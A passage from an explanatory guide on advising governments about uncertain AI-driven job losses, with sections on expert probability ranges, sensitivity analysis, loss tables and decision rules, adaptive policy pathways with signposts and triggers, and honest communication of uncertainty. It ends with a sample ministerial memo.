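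Combining extremes can also create views that nobody holds. The economist and the AI researcher both estimated 2%, but combining their extremes would produce a range from 0.2% to 20%, because the calculation pairs one person's estimate for capabilities with the other's estimate for the economy. That range is right if either of them could be wrong about just one link. The team should therefore also report the range of the experts' own results.

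### The climate precedent

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues used ranges for a very similar problem in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009). They asked about five abrupt changes that scientists could not model well: a near-shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the dieback of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions. Of the 52 experts who took part between October 2005 and April 2006, 43 gave probabilities and nine declined to estimate any.

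As in the ice-sheet study, the experts answered separately for different paths of warming, in this case three paths up to 2200. They first said whether each event was more likely than not to happen. They then ruled out verbal descriptions of probability that didn't fit their beliefs, and finally gave a lower and an upper probability. The questionnaire checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them.

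A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. The experts gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases for low warming but in only 10% for high warming.

Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, using only people with the most expertise on each event. Because they saw no good reason to trust everyone equally, they also let each expert's weight vary from zero to double its equal share and kept the most extreme result. They allowed for links between the events too. Experts gave a range for how much one event would multiply the chance of another, and a majority saw some effect in 12 of the 20 possible pairs. These were the lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events:

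| Warming above the 2000 level | Equal weights | Varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were almost uninformative, since one was 0.86 and the rest were close to 1. The lower bounds were still high enough to show that these events were not remote possibilities. Even under very cautious assumptions, the lower bound on the chance of at least one event was 0.56 for high warming. An official could use that to justify preparing, but a range from 0.56 to 1 is too wide to help choose between an expensive programme and a very expensive one.

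The method has two weaknesses that also apply to a survey on AI. The first is the non-response bias described earlier, which asking for ranges does little to reduce. The second is that asking about an event can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues argue that ranges reduce this problem because a doubtful expert can give a lower bound of zero.

Varying weights are easy to apply to the five forecasts in the previous section, which range from 0.5% to 60% and have a mean of 18%. If each expert's weight can be up to 50% above or below an equal share, the pooled forecast lies between 10% and 26%. If the weights can vary from zero to double an equal share, it lies between 3% and 34%. For an official who would act at 10%, the choice of experts can therefore change the decision.

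### Finding which inputs matter

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the result depends on each input. The simplest form changes one link at a time, as with the cautious and bold camps, but it can miss the effects of combining inputs. A fuller version draws all the inputs at random many times and estimates the share of the variance in the outcome that would disappear if one input were known exactly. Statisticians call that share a *first-order Sobol index*.

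*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. In this model, two things have to improve fast enough: the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and the research it produces per unit of computing power. Neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli drew values for six inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

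Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs, which a test of one input at a time would not reveal. Published estimates of efficiency progress also differ by a factor of ten. A survey team with this result should ask only about efficiency progress in its next interviews.

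In *scenario discovery*, the team runs the model thousands of times with widely varying inputs, marks the runs that have a chosen outcome, such as growth above 6%, and searches for a simple condition that most of those runs share. Two numbers measure how good a condition is: *density*, the share of runs meeting the condition that have the outcome, and *coverage*, the share of all runs with the outcome that meet the condition.

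In Tadepalli's results, for example, none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. "Efficiency progress is in the fastest fifth" therefore has a density of 85%. Its coverage is only 35% (0.2 × 85 / 49), so about two-thirds of the accelerations happen without it. It would work as an alarm, but its absence would not be a reliable all-clear. Efficiency progress in the slowest fifth would be a better all-clear, because none of those draws led to acceleration.

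Conditions on two inputs are often more informative. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with *h* and *g* as before, growth eventually explodes if the rate of automation is above 2.5% × (1 − σ). That threshold is 1.75% a year when σ is 0.3 and 1.25% when σ is 0.5. Their estimate for US business is 1.7%, so with σ at 0.3, a slightly higher value of either input would put it above the threshold. They estimated the other inputs with σ at 0.3, so a full test of a different σ would have to estimate them again. An official could watch the rate of automation, but would also need to know how far economists agree about σ.

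These searches are useful under deep uncertainty because they don't require anyone to agree on probabilities. They find the conditions in which an outcome occurs, and the official can then test policies against those conditions.

### The objection about false precision

A model can make guesses look like measurements, for example by reporting a growth forecast to one decimal place. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. Wider or narrower ranges would give a different figure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic".

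The choice of equation can matter even more than the inputs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the common assumption that AI progress is proportional to *A* raised to a power. Under that assumption, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. If progress is instead proportional to *A* × log(*A*), growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. The two curves can be hard to tell apart over a short period. Drawing the power 200,000 times would never produce the second kind of growth, because every draw uses the same kind of equation.

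This is a good reason to distrust a single output, but not to stop modelling. An expert who gives a 10% chance of a jump has also made assumptions about adoption, substitution and research, and nobody can test them until they are written down. In a spreadsheet, a critic can change σ from 0.3 to 0.5 and see how the result changes. The model is also more reliable for comparisons than for absolute figures. Slightly different inputs would change Tadepalli's 49%, but they are less likely to change the finding that efficiency was usually the tighter of the two limits, as it was in 80% of the draws.

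The team should run at least two different growth models, not just one model with two sets of inputs, and publish the spreadsheet. It should round probabilities to the nearest 5 points, or to one significant figure if they are below 10%. It should also label every input as measured, estimated by experts or assumed by the team. If changing an assumed input within reason would change the advice, the team should show the official that input next to the result.

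## Advising a decision-maker who wants one answer

A minister who asks whether the next AI models will cause an abrupt change usually has a decision to make. Experts who disagree about the probability may still agree on what to do, because the same action can be best across a wide range of probabilities, so the most useful single answer is often a recommended action. Whether one action is best under most of the experts' estimates depends on the drawbacks of each option, so the team should estimate those before it spends more time on the probabilities.

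### A table of losses

Suppose a finance ministry fears an abrupt loss of office jobs. It can wait. It can prepare by passing a law on retraining and benefits and building the systems to deliver them. Or it can intervene fully by starting large wage subsidies and retraining schemes now. The losses in this invented example are in billions of dollars and include the cost of the policy and the harm to workers.

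| | No discontinuity | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 120 |
| Prepare | 5 | 40 |
| Intervene fully | 30 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability of a discontinuity, the expected losses are

wait: 120p

prepare: 5(1 − p) + 40p = 5 + 35p

intervene fully: 30(1 − p) + 20p = 30 − 10p.

Waiting and preparing have the same expected loss when 120p = 5 + 35p, which gives p = 5/85, or 5.9%. Preparing and intervening have the same expected loss when 5 + 35p = 30 − 10p, which gives p = 25/45, or 55.6%. Between these probabilities, preparing has the lowest expected loss.

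The METR pilot found some realistic disagreements to test this on, although its questions were about AI research and extreme events, not office jobs. The median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress was 8% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. For the extreme events, the superforecasters' median was under 0.5% and the experts' was over 18%.

| Probability | Wait | Prepare | Intervene fully | Best action |
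|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 5.2 | 30.0 | Wait |
| 8% | 9.6 | 7.8 | 29.2 | Prepare |
| 18% | 21.6 | 11.3 | 28.2 | Prepare |
| 20% | 24.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 | Prepare |

Experts who give probabilities of 8% and 20% should both recommend preparing, so the ministry doesn't need to know which of them is right. If they instead give 0.5% and 18%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the first threshold, and the ministry's decision depends on which of them is right.

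The table also shows the value of settling the second disagreement. If the official finds 0.5% and 18% equally plausible, the average is 9.25%, and the best action is to prepare, with an expected loss of $8.24 billion. If the official could learn which probability was right before choosing, the expected loss would be $5.95 billion, the average of $0.6 billion and $11.3 billion. More research on this disagreement is therefore worth up to $2.3 billion, while more research on the disagreement between 8% and 20% is worth nothing for this decision.

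These conclusions depend on the losses. In general, preparing is better than waiting if

p > c / (c + b),

where *c* is the cost of preparing if nothing happens and *b* is the loss that it prevents if a discontinuity does happen. Here *c* is 5 and *b* is 80. If preparing cost 10 instead, the threshold would rise to 11.1%, and the experts at 8% and 20% would no longer agree. The team should therefore question the ministry's cost estimates as closely as the experts' probabilities.

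### Other decision rules

Minimising the expected loss is the standard rule, but it needs a probability, and the experts can't agree on one. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $120 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1.2 billion, though a government that would struggle to borrow in a crisis might reasonably prefer the certain loss.

The *worst-case* rule needs no probabilities, because it picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest losses are 120 for waiting, 40 for preparing and 30 for full intervention, so the rule picks full intervention. The usual objection is that it would make the same choice even if the chance of a discontinuity were one in a million. *Max-min* is the same rule stated in terms of benefits. It is often too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate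 and economics.

*Minimax regret* compares the loss from each action with the loss from the best action given what happens. The difference is the *regret*. If there is no discontinuity, the best action is to wait, with a loss of 0. If there is one, the best action is to intervene, with a loss of 20.

| | Regret if no discontinuity | Regret if discontinuity | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 |
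| Prepare | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Intervene fully | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule picks it. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose an adviser suggests a ban on AI in offices, with losses of 60 without a discontinuity and 5 with one. The maximum regret for preparing rises to 35, because the ban would have done better in a discontinuity. The maximum regret for intervening is still 30, and for the ban it is 60. The rule now picks full intervention, although the losses from preparing and intervening haven't changed. The team should agree on the list of options before it calculates regrets.

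Minimax regret can also work alongside probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain inputs within each climate-economy model, then finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models. A survey team could do the same with rival growth models, since economists can often assign probabilities to a model's inputs but not to the models themselves.

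A fourth kind of rule weighs *ambiguity*, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. One version takes the highest and lowest expected loss of each action over the range of plausible probabilities, and gives the highest a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α. For probabilities from 0.5% to 18%, the scores are

wait: 21.6α + 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6 + 21α

prepare: 11.3α + 5.2(1 − α) ≈ 5.2 + 6.1α.

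Preparing is better if α, the weight on the pessimistic estimate, is above about 0.31. An official who weights the pessimistic and optimistic estimates equally should therefore prepare. Intervening fully is never best over this range. The main objection to this method is that no evidence can show what α should be, so two officials with the same facts may choose differently. The result also depends on who set the ends of the range. If the range ran from 0 to 100% and α were 1, this method would become the worst-case rule.

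None of these methods gives policymakers a unique answer, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* acknowledges. In this example, though, preparing is the choice under minimax regret, under the ambiguity rule for anyone moderately cautious, and under expected loss for any probability from 6% to 55%. Where these rules agree, the official can prepare without deciding which one is correct.

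### Robust decision making

A table with two columns leaves out most of what could happen. *Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, tests policies against thousands of possible futures. It has five steps:

1. The analysts and the official list the goals, the possible actions, the uncertainties, and how these affect each other.
2. The analysts run a model of every action in a wide range of futures.
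3. They use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which each action fails.
4. They show the official the trade-offs, including how likely the failure conditions would have to be before another action was better.
5. They design a new action that copes with those conditions, and test it in the same way.

Suppose the ministry needs six months to build its payment system. In step 3, the analysts find that preparing works well unless the discontinuity arrives within those six months, in which case the loss is 90 instead of 40. In step 5, they add an emergency payment that uses the existing tax system. It reduces the loss from an early discontinuity to 55, but adds 2 to the loss in every other case. The emergency payment is worthwhile if the chance of an early discontinuity is above 2/(2 + 35), or 5.4%, so the official only has to judge whether the chance is higher than that.

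Sytsma (2025) applied this method to automation policy in RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future*. The model distinguishes *horizontal* automation, which replaces human labour in new tasks, from *vertical* automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures that differed in the pace of automation, the productivity gains and how much tasks depended on each other, and recorded each combination's growth in income and inequality, its regret and the share of futures in which it met its goals.

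All of the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard it was to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spread without help. Many policies could produce moderate growth, but far fewer could produce transformative growth, and only under specific technological conditions.

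An official can use the first result without knowing how fast AI will advance. But all the futures came from one economic model, so the result may not hold in a model where growth has different causes. As with Tadepalli's 49%, the share of futures in which a policy succeeds isn't its probability of success.

Lempert recommends using several models and having experts work out policies together with decision-makers and the public. A small version may be enough for the ministry. An analyst could test the three actions and one or two improvements in a spreadsheet, using the growth models from the survey.

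### Adaptive pathways

The ministry doesn't have to make all its decisions now. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* for Dutch water management, where a dike that is high enough for one metre of sea-level rise may be too low for two. Instead of predicting when the sea will reach a certain level, planners work out what level would make each measure inadequate. The steps are:

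1. Define success with a measurable target.
2. Find the conditions in which current policy would miss the target, known as its *tipping point*, and use scenarios to estimate when they might arrive.
3. Find the tipping point of each alternative action.
4. Arrange the actions in possible sequences, and remove any sequence in which an early step rules out a later one that the ministry may need.
5. Choose what to do first, which options to keep open, and what evidence would justify moving to the next action.
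6. Carry out the first actions.
7. Monitor the evidence and change course when necessary.

Suppose that AI currently displaces 50,000 office workers a year, and that the ministry's retraining scheme can handle 200,000. Displacement would reach that limit after doubling twice, so the ministry has two years if displacement doubles every year, but only one if it doubles every six months.

The next action is an extended benefit, which takes 18 months to legislate and set up. To have it ready in time, the ministry must start when displacement reaches

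trigger = limit / 2^(L/d),

where *L* is the time needed to act and *d* is the doubling time. With yearly doubling, the trigger is 200,000 / 2^1.5, or about 71,000 workers a year. With six-month doubling, it is 200,000 / 2³, or 25,000, which displacement has already passed. If the ministry considers the faster path plausible, it has to start now.

In this method, *signposts* are the indicators that planners monitor, and *triggers* are the values at which they act. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans test plans in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* by linking different trigger values to their outcomes. A lower trigger gives planners more time to act but produces more false alarms, so it makes sense to set low triggers for actions that are easy to reverse.

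### Plans for AI

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, give similar advice for the US budget without using a formal method. They describe four scenarios, ranging from faster growth that benefits everyone in proportion to a large, permanent loss of jobs in which all the gains go to owners of capital. They consider it too difficult to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

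Waiting for more evidence would let the government target its policies better. But Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the policy debate about competition from Chinese imports came only after the damage to American workers and towns was entrenched. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy owners, waiting could also make some policies politically impossible. They suggest starting a few useful programmes on a small scale, such as modernised help for displaced workers, because the government could expand these faster than it could create new ones. It could also pass laws that start some programmes automatically, for example if unemployment stayed above a set level.

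This is the "prepare" row of the loss table. Dynan and colleagues think such insurance might not be expensive, but they don't estimate its cost, which determines the first threshold. The policies they consider vary greatly in cost. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, which is too expensive to introduce just in case.

A workshop can also help find actions that suit several futures. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports that 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington in July. They started from two very different futures and worked backwards to actions that would be worth taking in 2026 in either case.

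A ministry worried about office jobs could pass the law and build the payment system immediately, then watch five signposts.

| Signpost | Trigger value | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | A model on general sale is at least six months ahead of trend | Repeat the economic part of the survey within four weeks; start training extra staff |
| Work inside firms | Half of a fixed panel of 200 large firms finish routine projects in half the usual time | Increase retraining places from 20,000 to 200,000 a year |
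| Office employment | The three-month average is 3% lower than a year earlier, relative to other jobs | Start extended benefits automatically; review them after six months |
| Insecure work | The share of young office workers who want more hours or a permanent job rises by a quarter in two years | Subsidise the hiring of beginners |
| Productivity | Growth, adjusted for how hard firms use existing staff and equipment, is 2 points above its ten-year average for two years | Revise revenue forecasts; review taxes on capital |

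The fourth signpost is for slow change. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the slower one, underemployment and unstable incomes spread, but headline unemployment doesn't rise enough to prompt action. A plan that tracked only unemployment would miss this.

The fifth signpost needs the adjustment because raw productivity figures can rise for temporary reasons. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. A broader measure of productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07%. A trigger based on the raw figure could lead the ministry to count on tax revenue that never arrives.

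The plan also needs a named person to monitor each signpost and a rule for ending each action. A false alarm about office jobs would do relatively little harm, because people who lost their jobs for other reasons could use the same benefits. A mistaken tax reform would be harder to undo, so its trigger requires two years of data and leads only to a review.

### When triggers come too late

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security policy on what AI can do, and labour policy on economic effects that statisticians can observe. Their example is a model that can help design dangerous pathogens, which is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Economic evidence is a better basis for labour policy because many impressive models may never displace many workers. But Sarma and colleagues warn that displacement could be too sudden and widespread for retraining and new jobs to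 absorb.

In the plan above, suppose office employment falls by 5% in one month and stays there. The three-month average is down 1.7% that month and 3.3% the next, so it passes the trigger in the second month. The ministry sees the figure early in the third month. If benefits start automatically, workers may receive them that month, but if the legislature must first debate a law, they may wait most of a year.

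Faster data can help. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a huge relief package before the monthly unemployment rate reflected the pandemic. Weekly figures had just shown 3.3 million new claims for unemployment benefits, nearly five times the previous record. But politicians already knew that businesses were closing, whereas an AI shock might not have such an obvious cause. Many state payment systems then took weeks to deliver the extra money, and no signpost could have prevented that delay.

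An earlier signpost is another option, but it may not settle the argument. Even after a clear jump in capability, the jump model's cautious camp (4%) and bold camp (40%) would be on opposite sides of the 5.9% threshold. The plan's first action is therefore only to repeat the survey and train staff.

If change could outpace any response, the ministry has to put protection in place beforehand. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources for early, scalable action, and Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends controls that depend on continuous monitoring of capabilities. Both require standing staff and legal powers, which are part of the burden of preparing.

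### False certainty

A team that recommends an action still has to report the evidence honestly. The economist Charles Manski has for years criticised policy analysts for hiding how much their predictions depend on weak assumptions. *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes six bad practices. The examples in this table are invented.

| Practice | Meaning | Example for AI |
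|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | Everyone accepts a prediction because an official body made it | A ministry plans on an official growth forecast as if it had no margin of error |
| Duelling certitudes | Rival experts each make exact but incompatible predictions | One report predicts 2 million lost jobs and another 300,000 gained |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst chooses assumptions to reach a desired conclusion | A lobby group assumes instant adoption in order to argue for subsidies |
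| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst applies evidence where it may not hold | A trial in one call centre becomes a forecast for all offices |
| Illogical certitude | A conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence | Because 80% of tasks could involve AI, 80% of workers will lose their jobs |
| Media overreach | Publicity exaggerates or precedes the research | A press release reports a 12% chance as a warning that jobs will vanish |

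Manski's example of the first practice is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation. In 2010 it predicted that health reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and participants in the public debate largely treated the estimate as fact.

Manski recommends reporting *bounds*, the highest and lowest values consistent with assumptions that people find credible. Stronger assumptions produce narrower bounds but are easier to doubt. In the previous section, the probability of a capability jump followed by an economic one ranged from 0.4% to 20%. Waiting is the best action at some probabilities in that range, and preparing is best at others. If the team also assumes that slow tasks will hold the economy back, it might reduce the highest chance of the economic jump from 40% to 10%. The upper bound then falls to 5%, and waiting is best across the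 whole range. An official who sees both results can tell that the case for waiting depends on that assumption.

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) considers several justifications for false certainty and concludes that it is defensible in a few limited contexts at most. One justification analysts often give is that busy politicians want a single number. In a well-known story, President Lyndon Johnson said "ranges are for cattle" to an economist who had offered him a range.

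### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate science for governments, uses standard terms for likelihood. The last column applies the loss table to those terms.

| IPCC term | Probability | Action with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Intervene fully |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Intervene fully |
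| Likely | 66–100% | Intervene fully |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Prepare or intervene fully |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Wait or prepare |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Wait or prepare |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Wait |

The official needs a probability as well as a word such as "unlikely". The experts who put the chance of a discontinuity at 0.5%, 8%, 18% and 20% could all use that word, although the one at 0.5% should recommend waiting and the other three should recommend preparing.

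The IPCC has a separate scale for *confidence*, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Most people would give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads with very high confidence. They might also give a new technology a 50% chance of succeeding, but with very low confidence. The IPCC normally states a likelihood only if its confidence is high.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave 0.63 to 1.01 metres as the likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A report on AI could similarly give a probability for an ordinary slowdown in hiring and describe a much larger shock separately.

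### How people read words and numbers

In 1951, US intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the report, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Experiments have found the same problem with the IPCC's probability terms. David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers in 24 countries sentences from its reports and asked what probabilities the authors intended. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Putting the numerical range next to the term brought the answers closer to the definitions. A key at the front of a report is less useful, because readers forget it or never look at it.

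Wording can also affect decisions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were far more willing to recommend a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told this was "quite uncertain", even though they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. A minister might likewise be more willing to act on "some possibility of mass job losses" than on "mass job losses are quite uncertain".

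Advisers who worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less can give a numerical range, which reduced trust in a figure and its source only slightly in five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. In experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people who received probabilities with temperature forecasts made better decisions about when to treat roads for ice, and lost less trust when forecasts turned out wrong.

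The results are less encouraging when uncertainty has no clear limit. Lauren Howe and colleagues found that Americans trusted climate scientists more when a prediction of sea-level rise included best and worst cases. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges could make the full effects impossible to predict. In a review, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among experts usually reduced trust or acceptance, whereas error ranges usually did not.

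This matters for a survey whose main finding may be that experts disagree. The team should report the disagreement, and it can also say how wide it is and whether it affects the decision. A minister can act on a statement such as "The experts put the chance at anywhere from 8% to 20%, and either figure justifies preparing." Most of these experiments used members of the public, and ministers may react differently because they have to defend their decisions.

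### What official bodies do

The CBO publishes one central projection with ranges around it. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, and that unemployment will be between 3.9% and 5.4%. These ranges cover all causes of uncertainty, so a reader can't tell how much of their width comes from AI.

The CBO's central projection assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to Dynan and colleagues. Quartz noted that the CBO's report does not include the widely feared loss of white-collar jobs. An average of 0.1 points could mean a small gain that is nearly certain, or a 10% chance of a full point and a 90% chance of nothing. The two cases would call for very different preparations.

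The choice of this number has large long-term consequences. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth would leave federal debt at about 136% of GDP after 30 years instead of 175%, if tax and spending policy didn't change. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that his own forecast would include a bigger boost from AI than the CBO's, but added, "I don't think anybody can know".

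The CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* covers four economic scenarios, which would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion over ten years. None of them therefore includes an AI boom that improves the budget.

Central banks have moved towards scenarios. For years the Bank of England published its forecasts as *fan charts*, with shaded bands showing the probability of different outcomes. In 2024 a review by Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, recommended replacing them with alternative scenarios, partly because the public paid little attention to the charts. The Fed states that its scenarios for AI are not forecasts. Scenarios are better than fan charts for explaining causes, but an official who has to choose between waiting and preparing still needs to know whether a worrying scenario has a 1% or a 20% chance.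 A survey team could ask its experts to give probabilities for a central bank's published scenarios.

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreement openly. Its 2026 edition treats slower, steady and much faster AI progress up to 2030 as all plausible, and reports that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces. Xavier starts from the report's "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, but those that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The report does not resolve this dilemma, because the right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the loss table, preparing unnecessarily has a loss of 5 and failing to prepare has a loss of 80.

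### When the office requires one number

Some offices can't use a range. A budget must contain one figure for spending on benefits, and a legislature can't easily compare two bills if each has ten possible costs. A single forecast is also easy to check against the outcome, which makes the forecaster accountable.

The team should first ask what the number is for. Suppose there is an 88% chance that extended benefits will cost $1 billion and a 12% chance that they will cost $50 billion. The median is $1 billion and the mean is $6.9 billion. The mean is right for a fund that pools many such risks over many years. The median is a better guide to an ordinary year, but it includes no money for the event the minister asked about. Neither figure shows that the government might suddenly need $50 billion, so the team should report that amount separately.

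If the decision-maker wants a single probability, the team should calculate it with the formula it chose before the survey and give the range in the same sentence, so that people are less likely to quote the number without the range. The same paragraph should include the date, the definition of the event and the level of confidence. If a plausible change in the number would change the recommended action, the team should say so immediately afterwards.

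### A model answer

This half-page answer uses the loss table and invented survey results.

> **To the Minister, February 2027: Will the next AI models cause an abrupt loss of office jobs?** They probably will not, but we advise you to prepare now. We estimate a 12% chance of an abrupt loss by the end of 2028, meaning a fall in office employment of at least 5% in a year, relative to other jobs. Most of the 40 economists we surveyed put the chance between 8% and 20%. Our confidence is low because nothing similar has happened before. The economists largely agree about how fast AI will improve, but not about how employers will respond. Those near 8% think firms will need years to reorganise, while those near 20% think AI agents will take over whole jobs without reorganisation. Six put the chance at only about 1%, mainly because they expect customers and regulators to insist on human staff. We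 recommend introducing the retraining and benefits bill this spring and building the systems to deliver it, at a cost of about $5 billion. Compared with waiting, this would save an average of $2 billion if the chance is 8% and $12 billion if it is 20%, but would cost an average of $4 billion more if it is only 1%. We advise against wage subsidies now because they would be better only if the chance were above 56%. We would reconsider if preparing came to cost more than $7 billion, or if large firms were completing routine work no faster by the end of 2027. Extended benefits should start if office employment falls 3% below its level of a year earlier, relative to other jobs. We will repeat the survey after the next major AI release, and by September at the latest.
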